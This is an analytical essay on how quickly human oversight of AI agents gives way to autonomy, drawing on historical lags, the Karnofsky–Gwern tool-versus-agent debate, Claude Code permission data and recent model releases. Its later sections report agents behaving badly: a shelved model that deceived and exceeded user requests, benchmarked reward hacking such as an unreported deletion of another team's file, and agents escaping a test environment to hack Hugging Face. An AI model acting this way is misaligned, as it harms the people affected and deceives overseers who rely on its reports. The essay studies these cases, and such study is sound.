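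It took eight years. In October 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Chinese companies also run large services. As of late 2026, robotaxis are an established business in some cities, but people still do nearly all the driving.

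If the capability date is 2020, the lag is already more than six years and has not ended. That date is early, because the cars could then drive only in a small, carefully mapped area with wide roads and good weather. Companies have had to test their cars in each new city, build fleets and win permits. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service the following year. Waymo still employs people who respond remotely when its cars request help with a confusing situation.

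### The software agents of the 1990s

The economic argument had an early test in the 1990s, when researchers and companies promoted "software agents" that would handle email, news and shopping. In 1994 the consultancy Ovum forecast a market for them worth more than $3 billion by 2000. The computer scientists Shneiderman and Maes debated the idea at conferences in 1997 and published excerpts that year in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

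Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that people would have to delegate because computers had become part of a vast, disorganized network, their users knew less about them than before, and the number of tasks kept growing. Past a certain workload, she said, "there is no other solution than to delegate". She didn't mind losing control over the details, just as she was happy to let a mechanic fix her car.

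Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland preferred "direct manipulation", in which people point at things on a screen and immediately see the result. He thought users should understand what a program was doing and take responsibility for it. In a press release for the 1997 CHI conference, his side's case was that people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

Most of Maes's agents were tools by the definitions used here. Letizia looked ahead through web pages and suggested ones the user might like, and Firefly recommended films and music. She called them agents because they were personalized to the user's tastes, acted without being asked and kept running in the background, but the user still did the clicking. Shneiderman teased her that he couldn't find any agents on Firefly's website, even though the company had once been called Agents, Inc.

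Kasbah, which bought and sold second-hand goods, did act. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9, and wait until late in a two-month selling period to lower the price. Maes's group had tested it with 200 people and was preparing a trial for 15,000 at MIT.

The boom didn't last. Microsoft bought Firefly in 1998 and closed it the next year. Narrow automation survived. Spam filters move messages without the user's approval, and eBay raises a buyer's bid up to a limit the buyer has set. Both act within tight bounds, and a wrong decision usually does little harm. General assistants that could shop on ordinary websites didn't reach the market until OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, 28 years after the debate.

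No program in 1997 could reliably read an unfamiliar web page and decide what to click, so it would be wrong to call those 28 years a conversion lag. They are still evidence against using demand to predict a date. Maes was right that people were overloaded and would like to delegate, but although that pressure grew over those years, it couldn't produce a working agent. Shneiderman's preference for control also explains less than it seems to, since people never had a capable general agent to reject.

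### What the precedents predicted for 2026

| Work | Machine matched people | People stopped adding much, or left | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 2016 | 2017 | about 1 year |
| Share trading | 2001 | about 2010 | about 9 years |
| Chess, 60 to 90 minutes per player | 1997 | 2014–2017 | 17–20 years |
| Driving | 2020, in one area | not yet | over 6 years |
| Flying airliners | 1965 | not yet | over 61 years |
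| Choosing military targets | no agreed date | not yet, in general | unknown |
| Online errands | 2025 at the earliest | not yet | just beginning |

Adding these lags to the release of GPT-3 in June 2020 or of ChatGPT in November 2022 would give forecast dates for language models. These forecasts are inferences, since none of the writers in the dispute made this calculation.

| Lag taken from | Counting from GPT-3 | Counting from ChatGPT |
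|---|---|---|
| Go | 2021 | 2023 |
| Share trading | 2029 | 2031 |
| Chess | 2037–2040 | 2039–2042 |
| Driving | after mid-2026 | after 2028 |
| Flying airliners | after 2081 | after 2083 |

Only Go puts the change before the end of 2026. A forecaster who gave all the cases some weight would have expected people to be working closely with AI in most fields in 2026, with agents in charge of a few fast or low-stakes jobs. The equivalent point in chess was four to six and a half years after Deep Blue's victory, when grandmasters were just finishing their advanced chess matches in León and the first big freestyle tournament had not yet been held.

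Even these dates are too early to count from, because neither GPT-3 nor the first version of ChatGPT could match a competent worker at most jobs. If AI matched people in some kind of work in 2025, the three completed cases would put agentization in that work between 2026 and 2045. That range is too wide to be much use without a good account of why the cases differ.

The range is also unreliable because Gwern chose the cases to illustrate an argument, and because completed lags tend to be shorter than those still running. The median of the three completed lags is nine years, but the median of all the cases would probably be longer, because the lags for airliners and cars haven't ended. A reader called norswap objected under avturchin's post that games with fixed rules and no hidden information are weak evidence about other human work. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had also generalized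 from chess, when centaurs had the advantage there. That is a fair criticism of Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't answer norswap's objection.

Office work can be expected to change faster than aviation or driving, partly because mistakes in a document don't directly kill people. Airlines also need a regulator's permission to remove a pilot, and robotaxi companies need permits, but in most countries a software company can let an agent edit its code without a regulator's approval. Excluding the dangerous cases narrows the range to between 1 and 20 years.

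Distribution should also be faster. Deep Blue was one machine, and Waymo has to buy and maintain every car, whereas an AI company can give a new model to millions of users on the same day. But chess suggests one reason for delay. A finished game has an undisputed result, so players could measure whether the human was helping, and it still took them about a decade of tournaments to find out. Few offices measure results that carefully, and a company that doesn't know whether its reviewers help may keep them for years after they stop being useful.

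## Giving systems more autonomy only after they prove safe

A company that would save money by dropping human approval may still keep it because an unsupervised agent could do serious harm. Karnofsky expected this kind of caution to hold agents back. In an email of 22 June 2011, which he and Tallinn published, he said people must be "very confident in the safety of doing so" before they let software act.

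The day before, he had offered to bet that development teams would use an early AGI in ways that were clearly "safe", such as asking it how to improve its own code and then considering the suggestions, or building specialized programs to improve one part of the system in a loop. He didn't think they were likely to give it an open-ended task with full authority to intervene in the world. So his condition allowed some narrow agents early on, provided their work was harmless enough.

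### How much evidence the condition requires

In a 2012 passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky described how a system could get more freedom, using the example of a tool that needs more data than it has. At first the tool only proposes ways to collect the data, and a person reviews each proposal. Once particular steps clearly work as intended, the programmers let the tool take those steps without review. He called this process "experimental and domain-specific", so a good record in collecting data wouldn't justify letting the system trade shares.

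Karnofsky gave no timetable, but his condition implies one, because it takes some amount of experience to become very confident that something is safe. Suppose each job an agent does has an independent chance *r* of causing serious harm. The chance of *n* jobs in a row without serious harm is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. After *n* such jobs, a company can be 95% confident that *r* is below about 3/*n*.

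| Harm rate the company will accept | Harmless jobs needed | Time at 10,000 jobs a year | Time at 500 jobs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 11 days | 7 months |
| 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 7 months | 12 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 years | 600 years |

The middle row uses the break-even rate from the earlier example of a $20,000 error. A company that considers only costs can drop review as soon as its best estimate falls below that rate. Under Karnofsky's condition, it must also wait until 6,000 jobs have gone well. This adds seven months to the conversion lag for the larger company and twelve years for the smaller one.

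A company would not have to wait 600 years if it could rely on other people's experience. A developer with records of 10 million similar jobs a year would have the evidence for the bottom row in 11 days. The implied pace is therefore quick for common, harmless tasks and slow for rare, dangerous ones. It slows further if developers don't share their safety records, or if new models come out often and each one has to build up its own record.

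### Competitors who don't wait

Karnofsky's condition describes what careful people would do, but a single careless group could build an agent anyway. In his 2011 reply to Tallinn, Karnofsky said that the first group to switch on a powerful system would probably win. If so, a long race is less likely, but one reckless decision could decide the outcome.

Karnofsky returned to the objection in 2012. He wrote that, according to conventional wisdom, letting a computer act in the world is extremely dangerous until one is very sure it will be helpful. He argued that a programmer who released an agent to gain power would be ignoring this out of "shortsighted greed", and would hardly bother with the Singularity Institute's theory of Friendly AI, which would almost certainly slow the project down. He concluded that the right remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

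This is a good answer to his question of whether the institute's research would help. It identifies who would be at fault and what might stop them, but it doesn't estimate how many such people there would be or how soon they would act. If ten groups could each build an agent, and each had an independent 10% chance of abandoning caution in a given year, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did so that year, whether or not greed was the reason.

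Readers of the repost argued about whether restraint was possible. One compared agents to the atomic bomb, which people built once they knew it was possible. Another replied that nobody seems to have built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread extreme fallout, but conceded that such weapons need massive infrastructure and political will. Once computers were powerful enough, building an agent might require only knowing how.

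The objection is stronger for the release of the first agent than for the shift of most work to agents. A reckless company can put an agent on the market, but a hospital doesn't have to use it. Racing would shorten the whole lag only if customers also felt they had to hurry, or if they couldn't tell a reckless product from a careful one.

### Permissions in Claude Code

If Karnofsky was right, we would expect users to widen an agent's permissions as they gain experience with it, and developers to hold back models that do badly on safety tests. Wide permissions for agents with known faults would be evidence against his view.

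The best data on permissions come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's API. By default, Claude Code users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

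That supports Karnofsky's gradual process, although it happened fairly quickly. These users had all signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so the most active reached 750 sessions within five months. Individuals may also have changed their minds less than the increase suggests, because people who distrusted the agent were less likely to reach session 750.

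Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) According to Anthropic, beginners check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also be giving it harder tasks. In both cases, people were still supervising the agent after they stopped approving its actions.

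The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. It rose steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. This is close to what Karnofsky expected, which was that systems would be able to act autonomously before people allowed them to. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, possibly because many new users joined, doubling the total.

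The API data show some caution about dangerous work. Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million individual actions for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. A person appeared to be in the loop for 73% of actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. The scores and the estimates of human involvement are rough, and Anthropic found that Claude sometimes inferred that a human was involved when none was.

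Complexity had the opposite effect. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Someone who relaxed supervision only after becoming confident in an agent's safety would presumably start with the simple tasks. One explanation Anthropic suggests, that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, is about convenience and has little to do with safety. The other is that experienced users may do more of the complex work.

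Convenience also seems to have shaped the product. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users can't start a large task and walk away under the default settings, because Claude Code keeps requesting approval. Some developers therefore turned off all the checks with the "dangerously skip permissions" option. Auto mode is a compromise in which a classifier checks each action for dangers such as mass file deletion before it runs.

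Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they approve without looking, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But the programmer Simon Willison argued in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue" is real, and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK". He also noted that it would not have prevented the action in question in 11% of cases. He worried more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. Karnofsky had pictured people removing a review step because the system no longer needed it, but in Claude Code people also removed it because the reviewers had stopped paying attention.

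### What customers can learn about safety

A customer who hasn't already used an agent for thousands of jobs has to rely on evidence from the developer, and developers have published little. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself.

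The most autonomous products were not the best documented. The AI Agent Index rates autonomy on a five-level scale based on the user's role, from operator at level 1 to approver at level 4 and observer at level 5. Its website puts chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, which give users little opportunity to intervene during a task, at levels 4 to 5. Business platforms are at levels 1 to 2 while a customer sets up an agent, but the finished agent is often triggered by an event such as an incoming email and runs at levels 3 to 5. Half of the 30 developers had published a safety framework of any kind.

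Leon Staufer told reporters that the past year had brought "much more autonomous agents" but no more information about their safety, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026). The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes disclosure as "dangerously lagging".

Developers may have run safety tests that they didn't publish. Staufer and colleagues used public information and didn't test the agents themselves. They also left out safety work on the underlying models, which nearly all came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Still, for most of these agents, a customer in 2025 could not have become very confident in their safety by reading what the developer had published. Evidence of ability was also thin, since only nine agents came with benchmark results. But a customer can check ability by trying an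 agent for an afternoon, whereas rare dangers are much harder to find that way.

### Models held back over safety

Developers' release decisions support Karnofsky better. Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models, so in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, to help them secure their software. About two months later, on 9 June, the company released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

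OpenAI made a similar decision in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

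OpenAI announced another pause on 18 August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI slowed down when the race objection would have predicted the opposite.

But the pause was short. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first report, with stronger protections against harmful hacking. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced hacking features. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explained that the safety work was meant to stop both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. Only the work on unauthorized actions bears directly on Karnofsky's condition,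 because a model that helps criminals break into computers is dangerous even if it never acts without approval.

The clearest case in Karnofsky's favor came later that month, when OpenAI held back a model it expected to be a better agent because it wasn't safe enough. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back for directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) adds that it was due to appear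 in Codex as well as ChatGPT.

This didn't slow agentization much. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market, so people who wanted an agent still had one, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. These decisions delayed particular models by weeks or a few months but didn't require anyone to go back to approving each action.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published test results that show how much safety differs between agents. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the job properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte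 file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
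| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

If developers released agents only when very confident that they were safe, a released model probably wouldn't cheat in most of its test runs. But the results don't show how much freedom customers gave these models. A company could use Gemini 3.8 Flash to draft text and never let it delete a file. Customers also couldn't have reacted in 2025 to results that Gray Swan published in December 2026. The fairest test of Karnofsky's view will be whether customers now restrict or abandon the models that cheat most.

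A good result wouldn't satisfy his condition for dangerous work either. Even 300 independent runs without cheating would only show that a model's cheating rate on such tasks was probably below 1%, and the benchmark's scenarios also differ from a customer's own work. But cheating in one kind of work may be a warning about others. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes this point in its headline, and InternetUA cites Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior. If so, a bad record in one kind of work should count against an agent in every kind, though it still has to build up a good record separately in each.

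Many faults were public well before December. InternetUA also reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security test. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 accounts of misbehaving agents from public posts, most of them by users. A language model sorted them, and nobody has verified the incidents. About 43% involved overeager agents and 17% destructive actions. Some 79% described negligible damage or a minor, recoverable loss, while 121 accounts described severe harm.

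People who kept using agents despite such reports were not necessarily reckless, since the break-even rule suggests that accepting failures can be sensible if most of them do little harm. But these users were not waiting until they were very confident that the agents were safe. To estimate from the reports how often agents cause harm, we would also need to know how many sessions went well.

### Confidence that an agent is useful or safe

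The permission data are hard to interpret because a session in which nothing goes wrong makes an agent look both more useful and safer, but is much stronger evidence of usefulness. An agent that fails at one task in five will disappoint its user within a day or two. But if an agent does serious harm in one session in 10,000, a user has a 93% chance of seeing none in 750 sessions. By the same arithmetic as before, 750 harmless sessions show only that the harm rate is probably below 0.4% per session.

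Users who interrupted Claude seem to have been judging mostly how useful it was. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. None of the common reasons was specifically about danger, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

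Anthropic's staff show the same pattern. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff probably knew more about the model's safety than outside users did, but the improvement Anthropic measured over those months was in the model's success rate.

So users mainly based permissions on how confident they were that the agent was useful. Safety had more influence on which models developers released (GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example) and on how much freedom agents had in clearly risky work. Karnofsky was right that people would extend autonomy gradually and at different speeds in different kinds of work, but most users accepted far weaker evidence than his condition requires.

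They could do so partly because they had a way to limit the damage. Anthropic warns that people should skip Claude Code's permission checks only in an isolated environment, where the agent can't reach anything important. A programmer who doesn't trust an agent can still let it run freely on a copy of the code, then inspect the result before using it. Karnofsky's condition requires confidence in the agent before it is allowed to act, but isolation lets people skip that step when the agent can work on a copy. Isolation helps much less with sending a payment or moving chemicals, where the agent has to act on the real thing.

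## Whether greater intelligence requires or produces agency

Customers' wishes and worries would matter much less if the most intelligent systems were bound to be agents anyway. Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system that chooses what to learn from should end up more intelligent than one that only makes predictions. Bostrom and Armstrong suggested instead that a tool that plans well enough might become an agent even if nobody asked for one.

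### Learning by choosing

Gwern's simplest example is active learning, in which a program picks the examples it learns from. Suppose a chemical is harmless below a certain dose and poisonous above it, and each test shows whether one dose is poisonous. If the program receives tests of random doses, it needs on the order of 1/ε tests to find the limit to within a fraction ε of the range. If it picks the doses itself, it can halve the remaining range each time by testing the middle, so it needs only on the order of log(1/ε) tests.

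| Precision | Random doses, roughly | Chosen doses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 100 | 100 tests | 7 tests |
| 1 part in 1,000 | 1,000 tests | 10 tests |
| 1 part in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 tests | 20 tests |

Gwern takes these growth rates from a 2010 survey by the computer scientist Burr Settles and notes that they come from a toy problem. The savings are smaller in ordinary experiments, where Gwern mentions gains of 50% or more for designs that shift effort towards whatever is proving hardest to measure.

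Choosing matters more when success takes a long series of actions. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip an object from a dataset of random movements, which would probably contain no successful grips. If a grip takes ten movements in order, with ten options for each, a random sequence succeeds on average once in ten billion tries. A robot that gets feedback after each movement needs at most 100 tries. This advantage depends on the feedback. Gwern writes that a program exploring at random in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* "might as well not be an agent", because rewards in the game are so rare.

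AlphaGo's switch from imitating human games to playing against itself changed its training data as well as its goal. The new data mattered because imitators tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. According to Gwern, Go programs trained only on human games can have serious difficulty with strategies so bad that no human would play them. Once a program reaches an unfamiliar position, it is likely to make more mistakes, which lead to even less familiar positions.

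Suppose an imitator has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and gets everything wrong after its first one. Over 20 steps it makes about two mistakes on average, compared with 0.2 if it could always recover. Over 40 steps it makes about seven, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of mistakes. This compounding is probably part of why early language models did so badly in execution loops. They had learned mostly from human-written text, which contains few examples of recovering from a language model's mistakes.

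Gwern also cites YouTube, which switched part of its recommendation system from predicting the next video to using reinforcement learning. The new method takes account of what a recommendation leads the viewer to do later. In a 2019 talk, the researcher who led the work called the change the "largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years".

The argument's weak point is Gwern's broad definition of an action. It includes attention, which lets a network weight some parts of its input more than others. GPT-3 relied on attention throughout, yet it left every action to its user. The definition also includes choosing training examples and adjusting a network's design, which a developer can automate while building a tool. A system can therefore make many choices while it learns and still only display answers afterwards. Gwern's argument supports agents in use, and not just in training,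 mainly when the system needs information from outside the computer, because waiting for a person to approve each experiment would slow its learning.

### The "trivial proof"

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can do whatever a tool can do, and can also act. When acting would not help, the agent can do what the tool would. The best strategy open to an agent is therefore at least as good as the best one open to a tool.

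This is correct about the best strategies that exist, but developers have to find theirs by training. Gwern therefore attaches two conditions. The agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and its horizon must be long enough for it to recover what it loses by exploring. Suppose an agent loses 10 points by trying out a new method, which then earns one extra point per job. The agent gains 90 points over 100 jobs but loses 5 over five jobs, so a tool that never experiments does better in the short run.

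Gwern admits that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. With a fixed amount of computation, teaching a model when to act leaves less for improving its predictions, so a tool may perform better until developers have more computation available. Gwern also accepts that someone could agree with the proof and still believe that tools and agents are equally intelligent, because the proof shows only that agents are "at least as good".

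The implied pace comes from a separate claim. Gwern expects the gap to grow as computers and datasets get bigger and tasks get harder. Together with the proof, this implies that agents should lead in capability throughout and that their lead should widen with computing power, but it doesn't imply a date. The closest thing to a date is a January 2019 quotation from François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, who suspected that automated search would replace all the recent handmade tricks for designing and training neural networks in less than ten years, which means before January 2029.

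### Six years of prediction

For several years after 2016, the argument looked wrong, at least for general systems. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the progress between GPT-1 and GPT-4 came from OpenAI increasing pre-training about a millionfold. These models did not choose the texts they were trained on or run experiments.

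Reinforcement learning played a minor part. To make models follow instructions, OpenAI had people rate the models' answers and used the ratings to calculate a reward. Gwern notes in the essay that raters easily fall for answers that are fluent but wrong, which limits how much a model can learn this way.

Prediction was much more efficient than reinforcement learning. A model in pre-training gets the right answer for every word, while a model in reinforcement learning may write thousands of words before getting a single mark for success or failure. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) estimates that reinforcement learning receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as prediction does. The current version of Gwern's essay also concedes that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". That is sensible, but it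 is hard to reconcile with agents having the lead at every stage.

### Reinforcement learning since o1

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists the main methods of training a model after the prediction stage. The most relevant here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and coding problems, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

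The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the clearest public demonstration in January 2025, when it released DeepSeek-R1. For an experimental version, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a text predictor, without first showing the model worked solutions. Its score on a competition math test rose from 15.6% to 71%.

The share of training computation that goes to reinforcement learning has risen quickly, although the estimates are rough:

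| Model | Reinforcement learning's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | about 1% | Ord's estimate for the first reasoning models |
| o3 | about 9% | Ord's illustration, assuming ten times as much as o1 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about half | a chart from its developer, xAI |
| Composer 1.5 | more than half | a statement by its developer, Cursor |

The first two rows agree fairly well with estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The Decoder reports that the reasoning stage of such models typically took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, at a time when the largest training runs, such as Grok 3's, took over 10²⁶ in total. The Cursor figure comes from Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Cursor's Composer is a specialized coding model, so it may not be typical. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to an even split but had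 not quite reached it.

Ord was pessimistic about what more reinforcement learning would achieve. On OpenAI's charts, 100 times as much of it raised o1's score on a math test from about 33% to 66%, while letting the model reason for 100 times as long raised the score from about 20% to 80%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to match the gain from longer reasoning. Developers could afford such increases while the starting amount was tiny. But once reinforcement learning accounts for half of the training computation, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, so Ord concluded that the cheap gains were almost over.

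Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the evidence for these rates was thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis, the charts had few points, and in another study one training method improved more than twice as fast as another. Epoch AI also pointed out that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they previously could not do with any amount of reasoning time. Time horizons have kept growing rapidly since Ord wrote, so either the returns were better than the charts suggested or developers found other sources of improvement.

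The best evidence that reinforcement learning matters comes from models with similar pre-training. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same text predictor, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training alone.

Anthropic has published its own comparison of models' pretraining loss and capabilities. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text and, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The index scores come from differing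 test settings, so small differences mean little, but the 12-point gap between the two OpenAI models is larger than the 10-point rise across the three Claude models.

Progress in general also sped up. In a recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observed that Epoch AI's index of capabilities began rising about twice as fast for OpenAI's models in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Many people attribute the later change to coding agents that help with AI research, but nostalgebraist suspects that the improvement in reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's speedup reached Anthropic a year later, and the dates fit either explanation.

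Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, also thinks that long chains of reasoning probably caused a speed-up. A model that reasons for longer on harder problems is choosing how much to compute, which is on Gwern's list of useful actions. It is still a tool if it only prints an answer at the end. Gwern was right that such choices would make systems more intelligent, but general systems did not benefit much from them until 2024, and the benefit did not depend on letting the systems act in the world.

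### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, replied to Gwern's essay after OpenAI had released GPT-3.5. Barak argued that prediction on fixed data is a hard method to beat for turning computation into intelligence, and described GPT-3.5 as an "intelligence forklift", a predictor that had consumed 99.9% of the computation, with a light adapter on top that made it a chatbot. Barak did not deny that agents would be useful or that people would build them, and did not insist on keeping humans in the loop.

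This described GPT-3.5 well. It fits current models less well, because a stage that takes half of the training computation is not a light adapter. Comparisons between models with similar pre-training also show that this stage accounts for much of the difference in their ability.

But reinforcement learning can't easily replace pre-training on prediction, which makes the first successes common enough to learn from. An untrained network that produced random text would almost never write a correct proof and earn a reward, for the same reason that Gwern's robot arm would never grip anything. Even DeepSeek's experimental version of R1 started from a text predictor.

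Developers also seem to have found new ways to improve prediction. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Barak might have expected capabilities to speed up by a similar factor, but they did not, and researchers disagree about why. Prediction now looks necessary but no longer sufficient for a strong general model.

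Even if Barak's view had been entirely right, it would not have implied a slow shift to agents, because people can put a static predictor in an execution loop, as Auto-GPT's users did with GPT-4.

### Models that choose experiments

Gwern's most direct claim is about research, where a system can choose its own experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well language models choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting data for pre-training, and split the work between two models. The model under test, called the Researcher, designed each experiment and interpreted the results. The other, called the Coder, wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours in total.

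Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder under the same limits. They used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. If a person needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It completed seven of the eight problems and refused the other. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, which was mostly salaries. The efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of speeding up.

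These results show that models have become good at choosing what to learn from, but they don't compare agents with tools. A side experiment suggests that the difference may be small. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 run its own experiments and read its own logs, its efficiency was 0.80 times the human standard, compared with 0.84 when it only described experiments for a separate Coder to run. The uncertainty is large enough that running the experiments could have moderately helped or hurt the model's performance, but there is no sign that it made the model a better researcher.

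A tool in Karnofsky's sense could therefore propose experiments for a person to approve and keep most of the advantage of choosing its data, but it would lose time. If an attempt involved 30 experiments and a person took four hours on average to approve each one, the waiting alone would use up the 120 hours. This brings Gwern's learning argument back to the delay from human approval.

In Barak's favor, better prediction can also reduce the need for experiments, since a researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each one's description and the results of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that the score would be the same as last time and the lowest error that random variation allows.

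The results also do not yet meet Chollet's prediction. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most of the efficient submissions combined published methods. The human experts invented nothing either, so the test may have been too short for invention.

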